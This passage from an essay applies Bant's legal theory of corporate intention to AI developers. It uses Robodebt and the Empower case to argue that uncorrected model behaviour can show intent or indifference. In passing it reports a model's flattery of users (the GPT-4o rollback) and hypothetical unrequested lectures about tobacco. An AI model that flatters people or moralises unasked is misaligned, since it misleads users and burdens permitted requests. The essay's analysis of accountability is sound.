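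Bant's theory also allows for such cases. She distinguishes the general intention to run a system from the specific intention to produce a particular result, and she accepts that companies can make mistakes. A cook whose food processor breaks down hasn't chosen to ruin the cake. But if the cook claims to be making cake and pancakes come out, the cook has to show that this was an error. Bant would conclude that the cook wants pancakes if they come out every time and the cook never changes the recipe.

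OpenAI's response to its 2019 model fits the first part of this well. The researchers redesigned the system, which on Bant's theory is evidence that the copying was a mistake. The rollback of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 is similar evidence that the flattery was a mistake.

Repeated claims of error can become harder to believe. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies the theory to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed debts from people on welfare. The government first said the scheme protected the integrity of the welfare system, then blamed administrative error when reports of harm emerged. The scheme continued until 2020. Bant argues that its design and operation suggest that the government, as an organization, had a blameworthy state of mind that went well beyond the mistakes and ignorance ministers and officials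 claimed. Similarly, if a developer kept receiving complaints about lectures on tobacco and didn't change its labeling process for four years, we could fairly conclude that it had accepted the lectures.

That conclusion depends on the complaints and the developer's failure to act on them. It would be just as strong if the lectures had come from a programming error and no rater had seen a question about tobacco.

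A developer might try to avoid this by never checking its labels or reading its complaints, so that it has nothing to correct. Bant's theory convincingly explains why that might not protect it. In an earlier Australian case, a company called Empower used untrained recruiters on commission to sign up students from disadvantaged communities. The regulator did not allege that any particular officer knew of any specific misconduct. The judge still found against Empower, because a system with those incentives and no safeguards reflected "callous indifference" to consumer protection. A developer that sets up a careless labeling process and never checks the results could deserve the same criticism.

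Indifference is a state of mind, and a company can be blamed for it. But a developer that doesn't care what its raters choose has no view on whether the business plan is better than the ethical questions.
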